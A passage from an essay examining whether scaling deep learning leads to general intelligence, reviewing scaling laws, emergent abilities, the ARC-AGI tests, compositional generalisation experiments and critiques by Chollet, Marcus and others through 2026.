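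Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of why their scaling laws hold. They calculated that the laws must fail by about 10¹² weights and 10¹² tokens, give or take a factor of ten, because beyond that point the formula relating loss to computing power predicts a lower loss than the amount of training text would allow.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion weights and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

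L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the losses from having too small a model and too little text. Training takes about 6ND operations, so doubling N on a fixed compute budget C means halving D. Loss is lowest when the loss removed by a slightly larger model equals the loss added by slightly less text, which makes N grow as C^(β/(α+β)). Three ways of estimating that exponent gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model and text should grow about equally. With ten times the budget, each should grow about 3.2 times. Under Kaplan's laws, the model would have grown 5.5 times and the text only 1.8 times.

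Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recipe on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Its ratio of 20 tokens per weight became a rule of thumb.

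Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the schedule that controls how fast the training steps shrink. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. As a result, developers spent two years training models such as GPT-3 on too little text, although Kaplan's curves looked straight. A replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found that Hoffmann's team had reported implausibly narrow error bars for the fitted formula, though its own refit still supported growing model size and text equally. A scaling law depends on the training methods of its time, so it can't by itself set a limit on deep learning.

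### From prediction to intelligence

In 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen drew a much larger conclusion from such curves. According to the strong version of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, once researchers have an architecture that can grow fairly uniformly, they need only train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict that data.

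Branwen reasons that because human writing depends on logic, causes and motives, a predictor that lacks them will make mistakes. He follows an imaginary model through training. At first it needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People guessing the next character of English manage about 0.7. Branwen argues that the remaining gap consists of everything the model still doesn't understand, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts, or whether someone in a story is still alive.

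A model might instead improve its predictions by memorising examples. Branwen replies that a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space needed for a general addition procedure, but the internet contains far too many sums to store. With enough data, the procedure takes less space than the memorised sums.

He also listed his own reasons for doubt. The argument had always seemed to him something like a magic trick. Training might need more text than exists, or the networks might be unable to form abstractions, or they might keep using their capacity on surface facts forever. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, and because its loss was still falling as predicted.

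The argument is weak in its step from lower loss to general ability. Scaling laws predict average error on text, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that whether lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks still had to be investigated. In one of Branwen's examples, a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than one that always chooses correctly. Learning more brand names could reduce the average loss by the same amount, and the scaling law wouldn't show which of the two the model had learned.

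Branwen said he didn't know what abilities a further 30% fall in loss would bring, and knew of nobody who did. Little has changed since. When OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that "Not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would come at which level of loss, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

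In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) presents the dispute as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic argues that predicting the next token can't be the same as general intelligence, because models already do it better than people. He adds that Einstein was clever because he could come up with relativity, and that knowing the theory afterwards made him no cleverer. A model might likewise hold a compressed version of human knowledge without being able to produce such knowledge. The believer answers that training on computer code makes a model better at reasoning in ordinary language. That is good evidence that prediction can teach a model something general, but it doesn't show how general.

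### Abilities that appear suddenly

If abilities improved as smoothly as the loss, developers could extrapolate them too. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that didn't seem to improve smoothly. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Three-digit addition became the best-known example. GPT-3 models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion weights got 1%, 8% and 80% of the sums right, according to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025).

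The most useful example for the seed argument is Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, once it had 540 billion weights. GPT-3's developers had suspected the design when the model was too small, and critics who name an essential missing ingredient today could be making the same mistake.

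Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps in ability mostly come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with independent probability p, and scores a point only if all five are right. Its expected score is p⁵. As p rises through 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, the score goes from 3% to 17%, 59% and 90%. The model has improved gradually, but a graph of its scores seems to show an ability appearing suddenly.

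"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tests whether apparent sudden jumps in ability come from how the models are scored. On multiplication and addition, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with scale when scored by the number of wrong digits instead of wrong answers. With many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

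The choice of metric explains many sudden jumps in ability, but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. Performance on two large exams still stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, then rose. A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some sudden abilities, while others appear as sharp changes even in continuous measures and inside the network.

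Newer experiments suggest that chance plays a large part in sudden jumps in ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training many copies of a model to add, each from different random starting weights, and testing them on longer sums. At many model sizes, the copies split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that couldn't. A researcher who trains only one copy at each size will see a sudden jump when the copy at the next size happens to land in the better group.

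Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the mechanism behind emergent capabilities. They used ten training runs at each model size, from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a repeated string of characters. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but every model at the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability each model assigned to the right answer jumped when its attention heads learned to attend to the right part of the passage. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared immediately.

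This is a rare measurement of a propensity in Popper's sense, because anyone can repeat a small training run ten times and count the successes. Size raised the chance of success, as the scale reading requires. But the team also trained small transformers on a version of the hidden-switch parity problem. The networks learned it when three of 16 switches mattered, but learned nothing when there were 32 switches and a middling number mattered. On one such task, a different architecture found the right pattern about ten times more efficiently than the transformer. So architecture can matter a great deal for some abilities, even if it hardly changes the average loss on text.

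### The supply of text

If a model needs 20 tokens of text for each weight, and training N weights on D tokens takes 6ND operations, then a training run of C operations needs about √(C/0.3) tokens. A hundred times more computation therefore requires ten times more text. The sceptic in Patel's 2023 dialogue used this rule. He guessed that an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations to train, which implies roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, about 100,000 times what he thought was available. The believer in the dialogue expected models to produce their own training data by attempting hard problems and learning from the attempts that worked. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040.

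The shortage of training text hasn't stopped progress so far. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, argues that there may already be too little text to make full use of 2026 computing power, and that there probably will be by 2028 to 2030, but that it is premature to say scaling laws have ended.

Better text can partly replace more text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, better text had cut the computing power needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of 12, and better recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about two million times fewer than GPT-4, so the figures may not carry over to the largest models. The finding complicates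 the second premise of the seed argument, which treats data as a known condition, like water, because much of the gain came from researchers working out how to select and clean the text.

### The slowdown of 2024

In November 2024 several reports, collected by a journalist in the Obsolete Newsletter, suggested that pretraining was no longer producing the gains it once had. Sutskever, previously one of the strongest believers in scale, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at coding. Staff blamed a shortage of good text, and said that training on text written by older models made the new one resemble them.

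The disappointment in these reports is compatible with the scaling laws. Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in early 2025, used roughly ten times GPT-4's computing power. On Kaplan's exponent, that should cut the loss by about 11%. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times the computing power of the one before. With returns this small, developers will at some point find the next step too expensive, even if the scaling laws continue to hold.

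The newsletter also pointed to OpenAI's o1, released that September, as a way forward. The model wrote out long reasoning before answering, and did much better on mathematics and science without a larger underlying model. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### What reinforcement learning costs

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared two graphs that OpenAI had published with o1. One showed that letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. The other showed that 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord also used estimates that 100 times more pretraining, the size of the jump between earlier GPT generations,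 improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more thinking. Matching that jump would then take a million times more reinforcement learning.

Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total cost at first because developers were using so little of it. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning for o1 added perhaps 1% to the cost of pretraining, and that using ten times as much for its successor, o3, raised this to 10%. Once the two costs are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by 5.5, since (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. xAI reported reaching about that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord calculated that a further millionfold increase would take five new data centres for every chip in xAI's existing one, and five years of the world's electricity. He expected one more cheap jump, then an end to easy gains from scaling reinforcement learning.

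Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Both points are fair. Ord's ratio rests on a few graphs from one company, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the original two. His calculation also holds the method fixed, as Kaplan's did. The calculation is a good argument that nobody can reach general intelligence just by scaling up the reinforcement learning of 2025.

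### Gains since 2025

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how much pretraining had improved. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or loss, of its base models, meaning the networks after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. As Mowshowitz reads the figures, the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the much larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss. The loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and further in an unreleased OpenAI model.

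On these figures, most of the progress at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025 came from training methods applied after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is evidently a poor guide to ability when models differ in later training.

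In 2026 pretraining became a source of gains again. Raschka takes the new figures as proof of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). They count against Ord's earlier claim that the scaling-up of pretraining had ended. Ord suspects that the shape of the loss graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on, and the models didn't all divide text into tokens the same way, which affects the loss. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern, because the recent fall in loss is large and coincides with rapid improvement in the models' abilities.

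Sceptics point to companies that spent heavily and fell behind. Marcus, in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, cites Meta's disappointing model and Elon Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right first time around". These cases show that money and chips alone don't produce a leading model, but they are weak evidence of a limit to scaling, because rivals with similar resources did better. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman maintains that the data clearly support further scaling, but grants that LLMs "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks requiring judgement.

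### Scale or extension?

Whether this record favours the scale reading depends on what counts as a present method. In 2020 the term meant training a transformer to predict text. By that definition the scale reading did badly between 2023 and 2025, when systems improved greatly while their pretraining loss barely changed. A defender can answer that developers had mostly stopped enlarging their base models in those years, so nobody ran the experiment that could have refuted it. They can also argue that reinforcement learning counts as a present method, because it is older than the transformer and Branwen's 2020 essay described a huge predictive model at the centre of an agent that learns from rewards on thousands of tasks.

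The extension reading fits better. Researchers first had to work out how to train models to reason in writing, using problems with checkable answers. After that, the same computing power produced much more ability. If the scale reading can be widened to include each new method as soon as it works, no result can count against it.

Even so, scale made the new method possible. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries can learn from a hundred attempts, but one that succeeds once in a billion will learn almost nothing. Patel's believer predicted in 2023 that larger base models would cross this threshold, while his sceptic objected that nobody had raised a model's underlying abilities by reinforcement learning. Nine months later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning.

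OpenAI's graph plots loss against date rather than computing power, so it can't show whether scale or better data and methods produced the gains of 2026. If GPT-6.2 Astra lies on the curve of loss against computing power drawn through GPT-4 and its smaller predecessors, then scale produced the gains. If it lies well below that curve, better data and methods produced most of them, and a proponent must expect researchers to keep finding such improvements.

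## Experiments on novelty and learning

Critics can accept the scaling laws and still reject the seed argument. The laws describe how well a network predicts text that resembles its training text, which critics consider a skill. They define intelligence as the ability to learn new skills quickly, and argue that deep learning lacks whatever causes that ability, so scaling will only add skills. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested this claim by giving networks problems that differ from the ones they trained on.

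### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, stated the criticism most precisely in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He starts from the fact that developers can reach any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. A person who plays excellent chess must be intelligent, because she had to learn the game with abilities she could also have used elsewhere. A chess program that plays equally well may not be intelligent, because its skill may come from the intelligence of its programmers.

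In a simplified form of Chollet's formula, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a task's solution that the system could not have reused from the best solution to its practice problems. It is zero if the test repeats the practice, so a system that memorises answers scores zero. If two beginners with the same priors reach the same level at a new game, the first after 10 hours and the second after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

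Chollet attributes any intelligence to the training procedure and considers the finished network only a "skill program" that the procedure has produced. This distinction has since become harder to make, because a finished language model can learn a new rule from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The learning efficiency of the training procedure and that of the trained model therefore need separate measurements, and a system could do badly on one and well on the other.

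### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. In one puzzle, every input has a red shape some distance from a blue one, and in the output the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. The test-taker then gets a new input, with the shapes in other places, and must draw the output cell by cell without being told the rule. An answer with even one wrong cell is marked wrong.

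The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, the expectations people seem to be born with. People expect objects to persist and move as wholes, some things to pursue goals, and small numbers and simple shapes to behave in familiar ways. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that nobody could train on them.

In 2019 François Chollet thought that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, could make a meaningful attempt at his ARC test. He also speculated that people could teach a human-level ARC solver a wide range of other tasks by demonstration alone. He warned that this might prove as wrong as Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would bring progress in general abilities. He added that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict anything else, and that the test's 1,000 puzzles might overlap enough to allow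 shortcuts.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles in the same format, but they take a person about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. ARC-AGI-3 came out a year later and consists of small computer games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets a few controls and no instructions, and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

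The Foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the scoring formula. If a strong human tester needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, and a system that beats the human can score only slightly above 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the system can think as long as it likes between them.

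The often-repeated figure that humans score 100% means that some untrained people can solve each game, not that a typical person solves them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it if at least two of them finished. On ARC-AGI-1, Solim LeGris and colleagues found in 2024 that the average participant solved about 64% of the public evaluation puzzles.

### How the scores rose

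The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did far worse. Scaling up pretraining hardly helped, and according to *ARC-AGI-3* even the base models of March 2026 did poorly on the 2019 puzzles. Two newer methods, test-time training and long written reasoning, raised the scores. Test-time training, in which a network keeps adjusting its weights using the few examples in the puzzle it is solving, reached 53.5% in the 2024 contest. Using long written reasoning, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024 at roughly $20 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power.

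ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI systems for about sixteen months. The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In the contest that ended in December, four teams passed 85%. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Her team used open-source AI without an internet connection, according to its announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

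Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second setup, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official software. Chollet replied that tools made for the benchmark were off limits but that general settings open to every customer were fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

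| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) | The Decoder |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
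| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | | Faisal |

GPT-6 Astra's standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games in the set. The run with the adapter cost about $340 a game. More thinking made the standard run cheaper, because a model that thinks harder needs fewer moves. At medium effort, it cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6%.

These scores would be strong evidence of efficient learning if the models had seen nothing similar before, which is doubtful. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on the older puzzles, the model's reasoning used the colour that ARC assigns to each number in the grid, although the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC. The Foundation believes that developers' training data covered the puzzles densely, perhaps because models had generated, solved and checked millions of similar ones. In Chollet's formula, that would greatly increase experience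 and reduce generalisation difficulty.

A narrow system can do well on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million weights, trained from scratch on only ARC data in about four hours on one chip. It solved roughly 76% of the public puzzles, about as many as large reasoning models do, but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Nobody could teach this network a wide range of other tasks, so Chollet was wrong to speculate in 2019 that a system that did well on ARC-AGI-1 could be taught them.

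It is harder to say whether the same doubt applies to ARC-AGI-3. Its secret games are deliberately different from the public ones, but Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of one familiar type of game before its first move, yet did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unusual way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. Nobody has published a comparable check on GPT-6 Astra.

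Astra turned each game into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Chollet had expected engineers to write a special language of grid operations by hand and build a program to search through it. Instead, a trained network came up with the language by itself, which fits the extension reading better than the component reading.

### New combinations of old parts

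Older experiments tested whether networks could apply a known rule to a new item, which is easier than finding an unknown one. In 1998 Gary Marcus trained networks to copy a row of binary digits, so that 1010 should produce 1010, using only examples that ended in 0. People who see such examples expect 1111 to produce 1111, but the networks typically answered 1110.

Gradient descent explains the error. The change to a weight in the first layer is proportional to the input that passes through it. The last input was always 0 during training, so the weights leading from it kept their random starting values, while the last output unit learned to give 0 every time. Nothing the network learned about copying the other digits could help, because each output unit had its own weights. Marcus concluded that such networks lack rules that apply to any value. The modern remedy is to share weights. A transformer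 applies the same weights at every position, so a rule it learns for one position is available at the others.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran a larger test in 2018. Their data set, SCAN, pairs about 21,000 simple commands with the actions they call for, so "walk twice" means WALK WALK. Recurrent networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got more than 99% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained them on "jump" by itself and all the commands with other verbs, and tested them on commands such as "jump twice". The best network got about 1% right, whereas a person who learns a new verb can immediately use it with "twice".

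The failure depended on the data, though. When the held-out command was "turn left", accuracy was about 90%, probably because the networks had already produced the left-turn action as part of other commands. They failed most of the time when they had to produce longer sequences of actions than those in training.

In their 2023 follow-up, Lake and Baroni kept a standard transformer but changed its training. Each training example was a small language with new meanings for its invented words, so the network could do well only by working out those meanings from a few samples and combining the words. On a similar task with 14 examples to study, 25 people answered correctly 81% of the time and the network 82%. Trained the same way on SCAN, the network made errors on fewer than 1% of the new "jump" commands, but it still failed every time on sequences longer than those it had practised. A year earlier,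 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had prompted an existing language model to break each command into shorter ones, and with 14 worked examples it solved more than 99% of the long commands.

Marcus used the 1998 and 2018 results in a 2018 paper that lists ten concerns about deep learning. He argued that it needs too much data, transfers poorly to new problems, has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, struggles with open-ended inference, is opaque, doesn't combine well with prior knowledge, can't by itself distinguish causes from correlations, presumes a stable world, gives answers that can't be fully trusted, and is hard to engineer with. He didn't want researchers to abandon it, but to treat it as one tool among many. The experiments on combination strongly support his description of the 1998 and 2018 networks, but they give less support to his proposal, since the remedies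 so far have been new architectures, training data and ways of prompting.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied a similar test to models that write out their reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* used four puzzles that a researcher can make harder without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The team gave each model 25 attempts at each size and checked every move with a simulator.

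Shojaee and colleagues found that on the easiest puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain puzzle size every model's accuracy fell to zero, and the reasoning models wrote less as they approached that size, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it made a mistake within about five moves on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that it had seen few river crossings of that size in training.

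Alex Lawsen soon published a reply with an AI model as his co-author. He pointed out that some of the river crossings had no solution, so the study had counted unsolvable puzzles as failures by the models. He also argued that a full list of moves for the largest towers would exceed the models' output limit, and that models could write a short program that solved a tower of 15 discs. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that had gone viral, and it contained errors, but its point about the unsolvable crossings was correct. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments using only river crossings that have solutions, and found that models could solve them with more than 100 pairs of travellers. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs.

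Part of the collapse would occur even if the model were equally accurate at every step, because small errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, it completes the 127 moves for seven discs 88% of the time, the 1,023 moves for ten discs 36% of the time, and the 32,767 moves for 15 discs almost never. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant kept errors from accumulating by having several fresh copies of a small model vote on each move. Their system completed more than a million moves, for 20 discs, without a mistake.

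That system received the strategy in its prompt, so its result is evidence of reliable execution but not of discovery. Marcus had acknowledged to defenders of the models that people also fail at eight discs, but replied that we build machines to be more dependable than people. That is a reasonable complaint about a product, but the models' failure to benefit from the algorithm and their early errors on unfamiliar puzzles matter more for the seed argument. Both results concern models of early 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's planning in unfamiliar games suggests that neither weakness was permanent.

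### How much a child learns from

Critics often illustrate how inefficiently models learn by comparing them with children. Most children hear between two and seven million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 12. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), by Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a similar example from games, the StarCraft program AlphaStar. AlphaStar learned from recordings of human players and then, by Bouchard's account, played 60,000 years of games against itself. Even if human professionals played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, an assumption Bouchard makes deliberately absurd, AlphaStar would have needed over 2,500 times as much practice. Some top players also think its results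 stopped improving because opponents learned its weaknesses over repeated games while its weights stayed fixed.

The word count leaves out most of what a child takes in. LeCun has estimated that a child's optic nerves carry about 10¹⁵ bytes to the brain in the first four years, about 50 times as much as the text in a large training run. But children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so sight can't be the main explanation.

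A more serious objection is that a child's brain has inborn structure and does not start from random weights. Evolution has already selected for brains that learn from this kind of world, so it seems unfair to compare the child's twelve years with the model's entire training. Chollet's formula allows for this by adding priors to experience, which lowers the child's score, but nobody knows how to measure those priors.

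However, the genome limits how large that head start can be, because Llama 3's training text takes up about 80,000 times as many bits. Inborn structure must therefore consist of a few very good assumptions or a better learning rule. The objection defends the model's performance but gives the scale reading little support, because it suggests that a compact design idea could replace most of the data, as Byrnes believes.

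Deep learning has found some such ideas. In 2021 EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of a game and practises inside it, outscored human testers on the median game of a set of Atari games after two hours of play in each, about as much practice as the humans had.

A proponent can also reply that it doesn't matter how much text the model needed, since the text exists. Bouchard answers that most skills leave no such record. There are almost no transcripts of psychotherapy sessions, and few films of factory workers using obscure tools. This is a good objection to any plan to train a model on each skill in turn, but it is weaker if a model already trained on text can learn the next skill from a few examples.

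### Bouchard's six problems

In November 2025, Bouchard listed six problems that research would have to solve before AGI and said language models had made no progress on any of them. A year later, progress has varied by problem.

Hierarchical planning is the ability to pursue goals within goals. To make a sandwich, for example, someone must fetch the bread, which means crossing the kitchen. The later levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games require players to combine what they learned in the earlier ones, and Astra finished nearly all of them efficiently. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a long adventure game with many nested goals. Models can clearly plan in this way on a screen, but neither result is evidence about whether a robot could do so in a kitchen.

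The most visible improvement has been in generalisation. Bouchard's example of poor generalisation was MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered 57 Atari games but could not have played a 58th. Astra can play games it has never seen. Bouchard also asked why no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any field. GPT-5.6 Sol has since proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. Ning's results on Witness are the main reason for caution, as they suggest some of the gain in puzzle games comes from practice on similar games.

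As Chollet's scheme would suggest, the trained model's data efficiency differs from that of the training that produced it. The model learns a new game in fewer moves than the median person, but its training remains vastly less data-efficient than a human childhood.

Continual learning, or learning after training ends, is the problem that has changed least. A network that trains on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, because the same weights store both. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a network that learned to add one to other digits. When they taught it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one. Developers avoid the problem by freezing the weights before release.

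Current systems work around it with better notes. An adapter keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and summaries replace the older parts of the record. According to Faisal, the prize-winning paper of the 2026 contest, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives a model a complete history of its observations and actions and lets it search that history with code. Notes were enough for games that take a person at most 20 minutes, and usually only a few. It is unknown whether they could replace the years a surgeon or scientist spends learning a profession. Some contest entries change a network's weights during the test, but only to solve the puzzle at hand.

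Learning from video also remains an open problem. Text comes in discrete units, so a model can assign a probability to each possible next token, but there is no comparable list of possible next frames. JEPA avoids this by predicting a summary of what comes next instead of the pixels. In 2025 Meta trained a version on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using the model could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in a new laboratory 65% to 80% of the time. Contrary to Bouchard's claim, the model did learn from video, but at a much lower level than language models have reached with text.

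Reliability has improved less than peak ability. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, on a test about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that would mean about 91% accuracy on each attempt, so an employer who needs 99.9% would still have to check the work.

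### When a test falls

In May 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 attempts at ARC-AGI-3 by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored under 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the findings. The findings covered only those two models, and within four months Astra had nearly completed the test. Failing a test is evidence that a particular model lacks an ability, provided that nothing masks the ability. It is weak evidence about whether the research track has a propensity to produce that ability, because the next model may differ in whatever caused the failure.

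A failure would be evidence against the propensity if someone could explain why it must recur. Marcus came close in 1998 by deriving the error from the learning rule. But his explanation applied to networks with separate weights for each position, and researchers could change that design.

Deep learning's repeated success on tests it once failed does undermine one argument against the seed. Critics inferred from failures on the copying task, SCAN and ARC that deep learning was the wrong kind of method, but each time researchers found a remedy within deep learning. Newer versions of ARC have also been beaten sooner. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 sixteen months and ARC-AGI-3, if one allows the adapter, less than six months.

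The record is weaker evidence that nothing essential is missing. Test designers pick tasks that people can do and current models can't, so scores on every new test start low and can only rise. A series of beaten tests shows that many weaknesses could be removed, but not how many remain. Progress may also have sped up partly because of prize money and developers who train with the test in mind.

The meaning of a score also depends on who did the learning. The Foundation's report describes one ARC-AGI-3 game on which Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with software that researchers had written after studying a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the software. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% came from the researchers. If the seed is the whole research track, it includes the researchers' ingenuity, and the result counts in favour of the extension reading.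 On the scale reading, the result counts for very little.

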